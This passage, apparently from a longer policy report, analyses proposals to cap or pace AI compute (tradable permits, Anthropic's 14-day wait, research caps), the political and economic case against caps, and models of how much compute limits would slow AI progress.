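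Mowshowitz reports that several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind welcomed the bill, but that one well-known OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, worried about caps set as a fraction of compute. A fractional cap favours companies that already have many customers. Google could easily use 80% of its chips to serve users, while a young developer with few users would have to leave chips idle, rent them out or do less research. The $1 billion threshold exempts the smallest companies, but not a company that spends heavily on research before it has anything to sell.

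### Tradable permits

A government could also let companies buy and sell the right to use compute. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, adapt the systems that the European Union and California use for carbon emissions. Unlike the other plans, theirs would limit the compute that companies use to serve customers, but not the compute they use for training and research. They want to cut emissions and help small companies compete, and they think a cap on development would be harsh and unrealistic.

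Their model has a company that uses *x* FLOP a year to serve its users. More FLOP give better results, with diminishing returns, so the model counts the remaining error as 1/*x*^*k*, where *k* is a positive number. Each FLOP costs *a*. Without permits, the company picks *x* to maximise

−1/*x*^*k* − *ax*

which gives *x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)).

Now the regulator gives the company permits for *F* FLOP, which trade at a price *b*. If the company sells *y* of them, it earns *by* (a negative *y* means that it buys). It will not leave a permit unused, because it could sell it, so *y* = *F* − *x*. Every FLOP then has a second cost, the price of the permit that the company could have sold, and the best choice becomes

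*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)).

Since *b* is above zero, the company always uses less compute than before. For example, with *k* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.01, use falls from 10 units to about 7.1. A company with permits for 10 units sells 2.9 and is better off than without the system, while one with permits for 5 buys 2.1 and is worse off. A company with permits for about 8.3 units breaks even.

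The result is correct but depends heavily on the price being fixed. *F* does not appear in the formula for *x*, so in this model the number of permits has no effect on how much compute a company uses. Any reduction in use comes entirely from the price, which acts exactly like a tax of *b* per FLOP. In a real market, the price would depend on how many permits existed. If every company were identical and had permits for 10 units, all of them would want to sell and none to buy, so the price would fall to zero and use would stay at 10. With permits for 5 units each, the price would rise to 0.03 and use would halve.

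The model also covers only one year, holds the cost per FLOP constant and leaves out competition for customers. A company that expected to lose users to a rival might pay a great deal for permits rather than cut back.

The way regulators would hand out permits creates a bigger problem. Each company's allowance would be its output, measured in FLOP, multiplied by a benchmark for power per FLOP and an adjustment factor. If the factor is 1, a company that matches the benchmark receives enough permits to cover its current output. One that uses 20% less power per FLOP receives enough for 25% more FLOP. Allowances would grow with output, so the "cap" would reward efficiency without fixing a total. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, but if it falls at the same rate as companies' power use per FLOP, they can perform as many FLOP as before.

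A government that wanted to slow the growth of AI capabilities could instead issue a fixed number of permits for research compute. Trading would then shift research to the companies willing to pay most for it. This works well for carbon because a tonne does the same harm whoever emits it, but with AI research it matters a great deal who does the work and how carefully, and the highest bidder might be the least cautious. Bornstein and Bedi would also let companies save unused permits for later years, which suits pollution but would let an AI developer stockpile them for a burst of research.

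### A wait before new models help to build their successors

Anthropic has already adopted a limit measured in days rather than chips or FLOP. On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed that frontier developers should have to wait before using a new model to improve the next one. He recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times, but Anthropic will wait only 14. The commitment, quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, bars the company from applying a new frontier model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" during those 14 days. Anthropic describes the commitment as an experiment.

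The wait targets recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one. Amodei says that AI cannot yet do this without human help but could soon. During the wait, the company can keep using all its chips to serve customers, run safety tests, and even do capabilities research with an older model. It only has to keep the newest model out of that research, so the rule slows the cycle without limiting compute.

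A fixed wait has little effect when development is slow and a large one when it is fast. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each generation, and automation later cuts this to 20. If no useful research happened during the wait, the time from one generation to the next would be:

| Wait | Building takes 120 days | Building takes 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 20 days |
| 14 days | 134 days | 34 days |
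| 60 days | 180 days | 80 days |
| 90 days | 210 days | 110 days |

With the 14-day wait, a fully automated company could still produce ten generations a year, compared with three or four under the waits that Amodei recommends. These figures exaggerate the effect, because people and older models would continue research during the waits. If the older model were nearly as good as the new one, the waits would slow the company very little.

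Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations would lead to dangerous capabilities, in which case 14 days for each would add 84 days. The AI Futures Project suggested in August that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, which would add several years on the same assumption.

The Straits Times attributes the gap between the 14-day wait and the 60-to-90-day one partly to pressure from investors. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion. In Anthropic's defence, Amodei proposed the longer wait as a law for every frontier developer, so that none would lose ground to the others, whereas Anthropic adopted the shorter one alone. But this also shows how little a company can do voluntarily when its competitors have made no such promise.

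Anthropic delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved staff to security work. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident prompted this. The delay covers one project, and the company can change the date.

A waiting period is hard to check because an auditor would have to confirm that the company was not using the new model for research on any of its computers, and that staff were not getting the same help from a product sold to customers. Lifland concludes that this too requires verified records of how the company uses its compute. The phrases "advancing the frontier" and "aimed at improving capabilities" are also open to interpretation, and for now Anthropic interprets them itself.

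### The politics of slowing AI research

Leicht divides pacing into input limits, safety gates and speed limits. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI progress, as a research compute cap does. Safety gates hold back further development until a company meets a standard. Speed limits restrict how much progress may happen in a given time. The categories overlap. For example, a waiting period works much like a speed limit, but Lifland treats it as a restriction on inputs.

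Leicht explains that input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving users, and Leicht sees a similar preference in David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI. Neither man is known for wanting strict AI regulation. A cap on research compute lets a politician promise both more AI for the public and less risk, and a company can present it as a shift towards its products. But Leicht warns that companies could game these limits fairly easily. They may give up little by agreeing to a cap that hardly restricts them.

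Safety gates have a different appeal, because voters are used to medicines and aircraft having to pass tests. Amodei wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. He also wants evaluators to work inside the companies. But companies, regulators and safety researchers would have to agree on what counts as safe enough, and a developer that failed would have a strong reason to challenge the result, with billions of dollars at stake. A gate may also cause no delay if every company passes.

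A true speed limit matches the worry most directly, since it restricts progress itself. It needs a measure of progress that companies cannot easily manipulate, and Lifland and colleagues suggest a combined index of benchmark scores, with some of the tests kept private. But a legislator would have to tell voters that a company may not release a better product because its last one was too recent. That is harder to defend than a ban based on a failed safety test, especially if the new product might help cure a disease.

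Leicht would use all three in sequence. He also thinks that people who oppose most safety rules could support pacing, because slower progress would give society time to adapt and make a harsher crackdown less likely. That argument may persuade some technology investors, but it will be less persuasive to people who distrust the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's concern about a commercial race but objected that the head of the company then winning it should not decide the pace.

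The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei asks for too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiate with China, and resume slowly only if the talks fail.

Leicht expects governments to try to slow AI soon, whether or not anyone has prepared a good method. Without one, he thinks they might close a company or two, ban new models or order developers to use all their compute to serve users. He considers these measures blunt. Lifland and colleagues list the last measure as their first option, because a government could impose it quickly and replace it with something more precise once auditors were ready to check that.

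## The case for building without caps

The opponents of compute limits include President Trump, members of both parties in Congress and much of the AI and data-centre industry. Most of them accept some rules. Trump said in July 2026 that AI needs some guardrails, "but you want to do as little as possible" (Bloomberg, quoted in Goddard, 2026, *Trump Wants as Few AI Guardrails as Possible*). The opponents mostly agree that the country should keep adding computing power and deal with any harms in other ways.

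Opponents of caps cite competition with China, lost economic growth and scarcer computing for small users. They also argue that charging developers would remedy local harms better than stopping them from building. The concerns about China and growth apply to some degree to every cap, including caps on research compute, while those about scarcity and local harm apply only to limits on buildings and power.

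### Staying ahead of China

According to the White House's *AI Action Plan* page, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards" and gain economic and security benefits. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum warned that a moratorium would be waving a "surrender flag" to China. Senator Fetterman agreed and wrote, "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China" (Daly, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction*).

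The full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. More compute produces more capable AI and lets more people use it.
2. The country with the most capable and widely used AI gains military power, profits and influence over technical standards.
3. China will keep building whatever the United States does.
4. An American cap would therefore give away some or all of the American lead.

This argument counts equally against a construction freeze and a 60-day wait before using a new model. It may count more against limits on research, because they slow the development of the most capable models more directly than a freeze does. It is weakest against local pauses, since one town's refusal hardly changes the national total.

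Supporters of limits mostly dispute the third premise. Scher and colleagues would bind China by treaty, and Amodei wants the US and China to accept a "speed limit". The Sanders bill would instead cut off exports of American chips. That would defeat another part of the White House's strategy, which is to promote exports of American AI technology under an order Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The White House hopes that countries that build on American chips and models will keep buying them.

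Supporters of limits can also cite Trump's statement that the United States leads China "by a lot". A large lead makes a short delay less risky, although how quickly China could close the gap depends on the chips it can make or buy.

### Trump's rejection of a slowdown

In September 2026 the leaders of three large American AI developers called for slower development. When Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he promised to give outside evaluators access inside Anthropic and asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day and said his company would match the commitment. Elon Musk also agreed, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

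Reporters asked Trump about this on Sunday 13 September at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He replied that "whoever wins with AI wins". He conceded that guardrails were possible, but said "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen. On Monday he posted that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage and put him on speaker. "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress," Trump told the audience (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

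The plan could hardly work without Trump, because companies cannot negotiate with Beijing, and American developers that agreed to slow down together could face antitrust claims.

On the same Sunday, Xi Jinping was in New Delhi at the summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. He offered to set up a BRICS open-source AI community, cooperate on developing and applying large language models, and hold training courses, according to People's Daily Online's *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II* (2026). He also called for faster work on a global framework for governing AI, but his AI initiative included no limit on the pace of development. His offer fits the White House's picture of competing ecosystems, since a country that gets free models and training from China has less reason to buy American models.

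China's foreign ministry was no keener on a slowdown than Trump was. On Monday its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the American debate "fear-mongering". A professor at the University of Hong Kong told Forlini that Amodei's letter was an attempt to keep a "vanishing market lead". Chinese critics suspect that a slowdown would preserve the American lead, while Trump fears that it would give the lead away. One agreement could hardly do both, but each suspicion gives the side that holds it a reason to refuse a slowdown.

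Before meeting Xi in Washington on 24 September, Trump posted that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026). Xi urged safeguards at the summit (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Two days after the summit, Trump said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not cooperate with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

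Xi's remarks give supporters of an agreement some encouragement, but accepting safeguards would not mean accepting a slower pace. Paul Triolo, an adviser on technology policy, told Forlini before the summit that Xi wanted a serious dialogue about the safety of frontier models and that any agreement was "a long way" off. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Amodei himself concedes that a limit both countries could verify may not be achievable. So the claim that China would never accept a mutual limit remains untested, and the American government does not currently want to test it.

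### Lost growth and delayed benefits

Data-centre construction has become one of the main drivers of American economic growth, and a slowdown in construction could derail that growth, as Boak and Daly (2026) note in *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers*. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet planned to spend more than $650 billion in 2026, according to CoStar News' *Growing opposition to spread of AI data centers reaches Congress* (2026). That is about 2% of US annual output.

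The 2% overstates what a freeze would cost. Some of the money goes abroad, and much of the rest buys imported chips, which add little to American output. A freeze would also free up electricians and gas turbines for other projects, though not immediately.

The benefits of AI itself could be much larger. If AI would eventually raise national income by 5%, a cap that delayed the whole rise by a year would lose the country 5% of one year's income. For the United States that is roughly $1.5 trillion, and each further year of delay would cost about the same again. If AI speeds up medical research, the delay would also mean that some patients die before a treatment that could have saved them is available. A research cap would delay only the benefits that need better models, while a construction freeze would also restrict the use of today's models.

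People who fear a catastrophe reply that the delay is worth the cost. If a catastrophe would cost the equivalent of 30 years' national income, the one-year delay would break even by lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 ÷ 30, or about a sixth of a percentage point. Anyone who accepts Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction will think the delay worthwhile, as long as the extra year makes AI safer. Trump, who has likened such fears to "hoaxes", would think the country had given up $1.5 trillion for no benefit. The growth argument therefore cannot settle the matter between people who disagree about the danger.

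Investors seem to expect restrictions to be costly. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the November midterms. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) connects the fall with the Democrats' victory. But share prices reflect expected profits, not benefits to patients or harm to workers, and they move for many reasons at once.

### Scarce computing and small users

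If demand for compute grows and supply cannot, prices rise. The largest AI companies have their own data centres or long contracts, so smaller customers would probably feel the shortage first.

In a hypothetical market with 100 units of compute, large companies use 80 and smaller customers, such as universities and start-ups, rent the other 20 by the hour. If the government freezes construction for a year and the large companies' needs grow by 10%, they take 88 units and leave 12, so the smaller customers lose 40% of their supply. The rental price rises until enough of them stop renting. The freeze also makes existing data centres more valuable, which benefits the companies that the sponsors of the Sanders bill most distrust.

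This is a good argument against a long freeze, and against any megawatt cap that grows more slowly than demand. It does not apply to a cap on research compute, which shifts chips from research to serving customers. Nor does it apply to a cap on the compute used in a single training run, which leaves companies free to add capacity for users.

Supporters of construction limits could answer that better software gets more work out of each chip, so 12 units next year might serve as many people as 20 do now. They could add that governments can protect users who could not outbid a large company, as New York did when it exempted its universities' AI consortium from the permit pause. But an exemption for universities does not help start-ups or small businesses.

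### Charging developers their full costs

Many opponents of caps accept that data centres can harm their neighbours and other electricity customers, but they would rather make developers pay for the harm. A developer that bears the full cost of new power lines and power stations will build only where the data centre is worth more than that cost, and officials do not have to guess the right limit in megawatts.

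On this view new data centres can even lower other people's bills. A utility's average rate is roughly its costs divided by its sales, and many of its costs, such as existing power lines, stay the same when sales grow. An imaginary utility with costs of $1 billion a year and sales of 10 million megawatt-hours (MWh) might gain data centres that buy another 2 million:

| | Annual costs | Sales used to set rates | Average rate |
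|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centres | $1.0 billion | 10 million MWh | $100 per MWh |
| They add $100 million in costs | $1.1 billion | 12 million MWh | $92 per MWh |
| They add $300 million in costs | $1.3 billion | 12 million MWh | $108 per MWh |
| They add $100 million, but the utility uses the old sales figure | $1.1 billion | 10 million MWh | $110 per MWh |

Rates fall as long as the data centres add less than $200 million. Some utilities combine old sales figures with new costs to lock in higher rates, a problem Burgess (2026) raises in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* In the last row, a utility that did this would collect $220 million a year more than its costs.

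The White House has tried to secure full payment through a voluntary promise. On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They agreed to:

- build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centres;
- pay for the grid upgrades that their sites require;
- negotiate separate rates, and pay for the power provided for them even if they do not use it;
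- hire and train local people;
- help grid operators in emergencies, where possible by making backup generators available.

The pledge is narrower than an earlier draft. In February, PYMNTS's *White House Eyes Voluntary Agreement with AI Companies on Data Center Costs* (2026) described a version that also covered water use, noise and traffic. The five commitments include none of these, so a company could keep every commitment without limiting the noise its neighbours hear.

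Trump expanded the pledge on 23 July. By then 23 governors, all Republicans, and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, had signed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) said the pledge covered 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. Trump promised that bills would fall, but the consultancy ICF has forecast that growing demand could raise them by 15% to 40% by 2030.

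The main complaint about the pledge is that it remains nonbinding. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for a Californian consumer group, told Boak and Daly that signatories were opposing state efforts "to force them to deliver on their promises". McLaughlin's *NC leaders push Duke Energy* (2026) reports that North Carolina's governor and attorney general want Duke Energy, which signed in July, to accept enforceable terms.

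Legislators have started to write protections for electricity customers into law. Florida adopted a law in May that, according to its governor, stops utilities from passing data centres' energy costs to homes and small businesses. On 16 September the US House passed a bill to protect other customers from data-centre costs. Howland (2026) reported in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* that analysts expected the bill mainly to reinforce a change states were already making, and doubted that the Senate would pass it before the midterms. The permitting act BAAJA has a similar aim.

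If these rules work, electricity bills become a much weaker reason for a freeze. Regulators would still have to decide who should pay for a regional power line that serves a data centre and a million homes. Disputes over noise and local consent would be even harder to settle, because some residents would refuse any payment. Charging for electricity also does not reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

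### Faster permits and grid connections

The federal government has tried to speed up construction, while campaigners have pressed for limits. Trump's July 2025 order on data-centre permits covers AI projects that need more than 100 MW of new power, along with the power plants and lines that serve them. The Sanders bill would halt many of the same sites. The order directs agencies to shorten environmental reviews and offer federal land. But an order to federal agencies cannot grant a rezoning or a state air permit, so it helps most where a project needs federal approval.

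Grid connections affect more projects. In October 2025 the energy secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider new rules for large electricity users. White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* explains that on 18 June 2026 FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to show that their existing rules for connecting large users were fair or else revise them. The operators had until 17 August to respond, according to the law firm Linklaters. FERC chose not to impose a single national set of terms (Willkie, 2026), so the changes will come region by region.

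In December 2025, FERC had already ordered PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, to create new options for data centres beside power plants, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers*. These include a "non-firm" service, under which PJM can cut a customer's supply when the grid is short of power. Ireland also attaches conditions to grid connections, but it aims to protect a full grid, while FERC mainly wants to connect large users sooner.

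In January 2026 the White House and governors in the PJM region signed principles for building more than $15 billion of new power plants, with data centres paying for the generation built for them. By July the White House was complaining that PJM had failed to carry out the principles.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. "There's only going to be one winner," he said, according to Fine Day Radio. He argued that Chinese companies can get approval from one central government, while American companies might need it from 50 states.

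Trump's executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court and White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override them, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The draft was to spare state rules on data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. It would therefore probably have left New York's permit pause in place, but California's SB 27, which limits how developers use their chips, would have been an obvious target.

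Congress has not passed such a law. The White House sent it a framework in March 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed blocking state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, but it gave the federal government power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Preemption can therefore come with stricter federal rules. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms, though they think the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

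Supporters of state limits reply that Congress should pass protections before it removes any. One safety group said the Obernolte and Trahan draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

### AI Growth Zones in the United Kingdom

The British government has chosen places for rapid growth, called AI Growth Zones. It announced the first in January 2025, at Culham in Oxfordshire, and later asked for sites that could secure at least 500 MW. By January 2026 it had added zones in north-east England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland. Ministers promise earlier grid connections and help with planning in these zones. Developers still need finance, planning permission and a working connection, so the number of zones is a poor guide to how much capacity will open.

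In November 2025 the government also promised cheaper electricity for data centres in some zones from April 2027, with a discount of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland. At the full discount, a site drawing a constant 100 MW would save about £21 million a year.

Scottish wind farms often produce more power than the lines to England can carry, and the system operator then pays some of them to switch off. A data centre in Scotland can use that power and reduce those payments, which is the reason for offering it a discount, even though this seems to conflict with charging developers their full costs. Other customers lose nothing if the discount is no larger than the saving, but any excess is a subsidy from them or from taxpayers.

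Supporters of capacity caps would object more to the faster grid connections. Where the grid has little spare capacity, moving a 500 MW zone up the queue can leave factories and new homes waiting longer. This problem led Ireland and Amsterdam to restrict data centres.

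## Would limiting capacity slow AI progress?

Limiting computing capacity might slow AI progress, as supporters hope and opponents fear, but both may be wrong about how much. A limit on chips or buildings would not directly restrict algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same capability from less compute. But researchers find these methods largely by running experiments, which also need compute, so the effect of a limit depends heavily on how much algorithmic progress relies on those experiments.

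### A simple model

Researchers combine growth in compute and improvements in methods into "effective compute", the amount of computation that older methods would need for the same result. If compute grows 4-fold a year and better methods make each FLOP three times as effective each year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. If a government froze compute at its present level and methods kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow 3-fold a year.

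AI capabilities tend to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute multiplies by a given factor, so rates of progress should be compared using logarithms. Under a freeze, effective compute would grow 3-fold a year instead of 12-fold, and progress would continue at log 3 ÷ log 12, or 44%, of its former pace, rather than a quarter. If the government instead capped compute growth at a doubling each year, effective compute would grow 6-fold and the pace would be log 6 ÷ log 12, or 72%. A year's progress at the former pace would take about 27 months under the freeze and 17 under the cap.

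Current estimates of growth in compute and improvement in methods vary. Compute for frontier training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, while the capacity the whole industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of improvement in methods from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from methods | Pace if compute is frozen | Pace if compute may double each year |
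|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 44% | 72% |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 41% | 66% |
| 5-fold | 60-fold | 72% | 84% |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 55% | 89% |
| 2.5-fold | 60-fold | 82% | 96% |

If the highest estimate of algorithmic progress is right, compute limits would do little to slow AI progress and would quickly go out of date. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would fit under the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty after about four years if algorithmic efficiency improved 3-fold a year, but after just over one year if it improved 60-fold a year.

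Some direct measurements are near the lower end. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the training needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 had fallen 700-fold by 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year. This figure covers only how well a model predicts text, at a level that is now very modest. A fuller measure would also count gains on practical tasks.

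### If better methods depend on compute

The table assumes that methods would keep improving at full speed without any new chips. If half of their improvement depends on growing compute, a freeze leaves only half as much progress. These figures use the first example, with 4-fold growth in compute and 3-fold gains from methods:

| Share of gains from methods that depends on compute growth | Pace after a freeze | Pace if compute may double each year |
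|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 72% |
| Half | 22% | 61% |
| All | Falls towards zero | 50% |

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the assumption in the last row. They use a standard economic model of research, in which the rate at which efficiency *A* improves is proportional to

*A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*.

The growth rate of efficiency, *A*, is proportional to *E*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*, where *E* is the compute used for experiments, *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β*, which is positive, allows for ideas becoming harder to find. For that rate to hold steady, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so efficiency grows at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of experimental compute. If the growth rates of training and experimental compute both halve, the rate of progress eventually halves too.

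In this model, a freeze takes effect gradually because researchers can keep experimenting on the chips they have. If *β* is 1, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year instead of tripling. In the example, overall progress is about 30% as fast as before in the first year of the freeze, 17% in the second and 12% in the third.

Better methods can also depend on compute because some of them help more at larger scale. An earlier estimate put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain by training small language models with and without the main inventions of the period. The inventions they tested gave a combined gain of less than 10-fold at that scale, and the researchers estimate that the untested ones added less than another 10-fold.

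Most of the rest seems to come from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grew from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against data accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain, on a logarithmic scale.

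Some of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of new ideas may therefore have come from a few old ideas that helped more as compute budgets grew, and that progress would stop under a freeze. But the experiments used tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), so the extrapolation covers many orders of magnitude. It also applies only to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

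### Estimates of the delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimated how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay particular milestones. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a person. The time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady rate. Under OpenAI's projections of its own spending, compute growth slows from about 2028, and they assumed that the time horizon's growth would slow in proportion.

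With the slowdown, an AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is about seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

Two trends can rise steadily together without one causing the other, so Whitfill and colleagues also tested part of the model. They compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers varied the training compute but kept the methods largely the same. Within each family, time horizon rose with training compute at a similar and fairly constant rate, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it does not test the assumption behind the long delays, which is that research needs growing compute.

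That assumption also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without more chips. METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace and guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which makes such a singularity harder to rule out. If METR is right, research labour matters as well as compute, and AI can supply more of it.

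Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explores how far extra labour could go on a fixed stock of chips. It uses an economic formula in which labour and compute can partly replace each other. If *L* is research labour and compute is fixed at 1, then with equal weights the pace of software progress is

(½*L*^*ρ* + ½)^(1/*ρ*).

The number *ρ* measures how easily labour can replace compute. At −0.2, a hundred times as much labour makes progress about six times as fast, and no amount of labour can make it more than 32 times as fast. At −1, the limit is twice as fast. The AI researchers also need chips to run on, and a freeze makes chips scarce, although better methods reduce how many each one needs.

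Cunningham and colleagues argue that such progress would accelerate, even with compute and human labour held constant, if a 1% improvement in methods raised the rate of discovery by more than 1%. They add up two effects. The direct effect is that each discovery makes the next one easier or harder. The indirect effect is that better methods produce more capable AI, which then helps with research. For example, a direct effect of 0.4% and an indirect effect of 0.5% total 0.9%, so growth would fade. With an indirect effect of 0.7%, the total would be 1.1% and growth would accelerate.

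To apply this to real data, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, with signs that it is rising. While the figure stays well below 15%, a compute freeze would probably slow progress substantially. Above that level, progress could speed up despite a freeze, unless a shortage of compute for experiments weakened the effect again.

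### The one-year estimate for a research cap

In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. They expect an intelligence explosion to follow, in which AI's own research drives extremely rapid improvement. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay this by about a year.

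Capping capabilities work at 15% of compute could produce a delay of that size. Such work takes 66% of compute at Larsen and Dean's example company, so the cap would cut its compute 4.4-fold. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project expects ten times as much compute to make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, a 4.4-fold cut would make the explosion about 2.8 times slower. Work that would have taken six and a half months would take 18, a delay of just under a year.

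The estimate therefore depends on how soon the explosion would otherwise come and how strongly compute limits research. It also holds only if companies obey the cap from the first day. The group's August model of a much stricter rule did allow for some leakage. In that model, Lifland and colleagues left 5% of compute for capabilities research and assumed that safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would.

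There are good reasons to treat the one-year figure as a guess. Even under the most aggressive version of the group's forecasting model, the acceleration the group now infers from METR's report had less than a 4% chance. No law will impose a cap in January. California's SB 27 would start in April at the earliest, and Lifland and colleagues describe a delay of "a year or so" from that bill as quite optimistic. Larsen and Dean themselves think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover.

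### Diminishing returns and falling costs

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, doubt that a large advantage in compute stays valuable. They measure a model by its loss, a score for how badly it predicts text. In their formula, part of the loss can never disappear, and each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the rest. The first tenfold increase therefore reduces the loss much more than the fifth.

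One analysis compares a company whose spending on compute grows about 3.6-fold a year with someone who always spends $1,000. Both benefit as hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and methods 2.8-fold. The company's lead, measured in loss, grows for a little over three years and then shrinks, because its extra compute has less and less loss left to remove. With an older estimate of how loss depends on compute, the lead peaks after about ten years.

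If this is right, holding back the largest developers would reduce their capabilities less than their spending suggests, and smaller developers would eventually come close to them anyway. This is a stronger objection to limits meant to prevent anyone from gaining a capability than to limits meant to slow the leaders. However, smaller developers catch up only because hardware and methods keep improving, and freezing the leaders' research compute could slow the improvement in methods.

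Loss may also be a poor guide to what AI can do. A slight improvement in predicting text could let a model finish a month-long project instead of failing halfway, and on METR's measure the returns to compute have not obviously diminished. The paper also acknowledges that its model may not apply when developers train AI on its own output or by trial and error, as they increasingly do.

The falling cost of AI is a more practical problem for caps. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

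The falling cost of running models suggests that a fixed number of chips could soon do far more work at today's level of capability, including the work of AI research assistants. It does not show that the most capable models would keep improving under a freeze, since costs fall partly because developers first build a stronger model and then train a small one to imitate it.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calculates how long a leader could pause before a rival caught up. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly if a pause also reduces the compute available for experiments, and he thinks limits focused on compute could probably work for at least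 a few years.

### Why a construction freeze acts late

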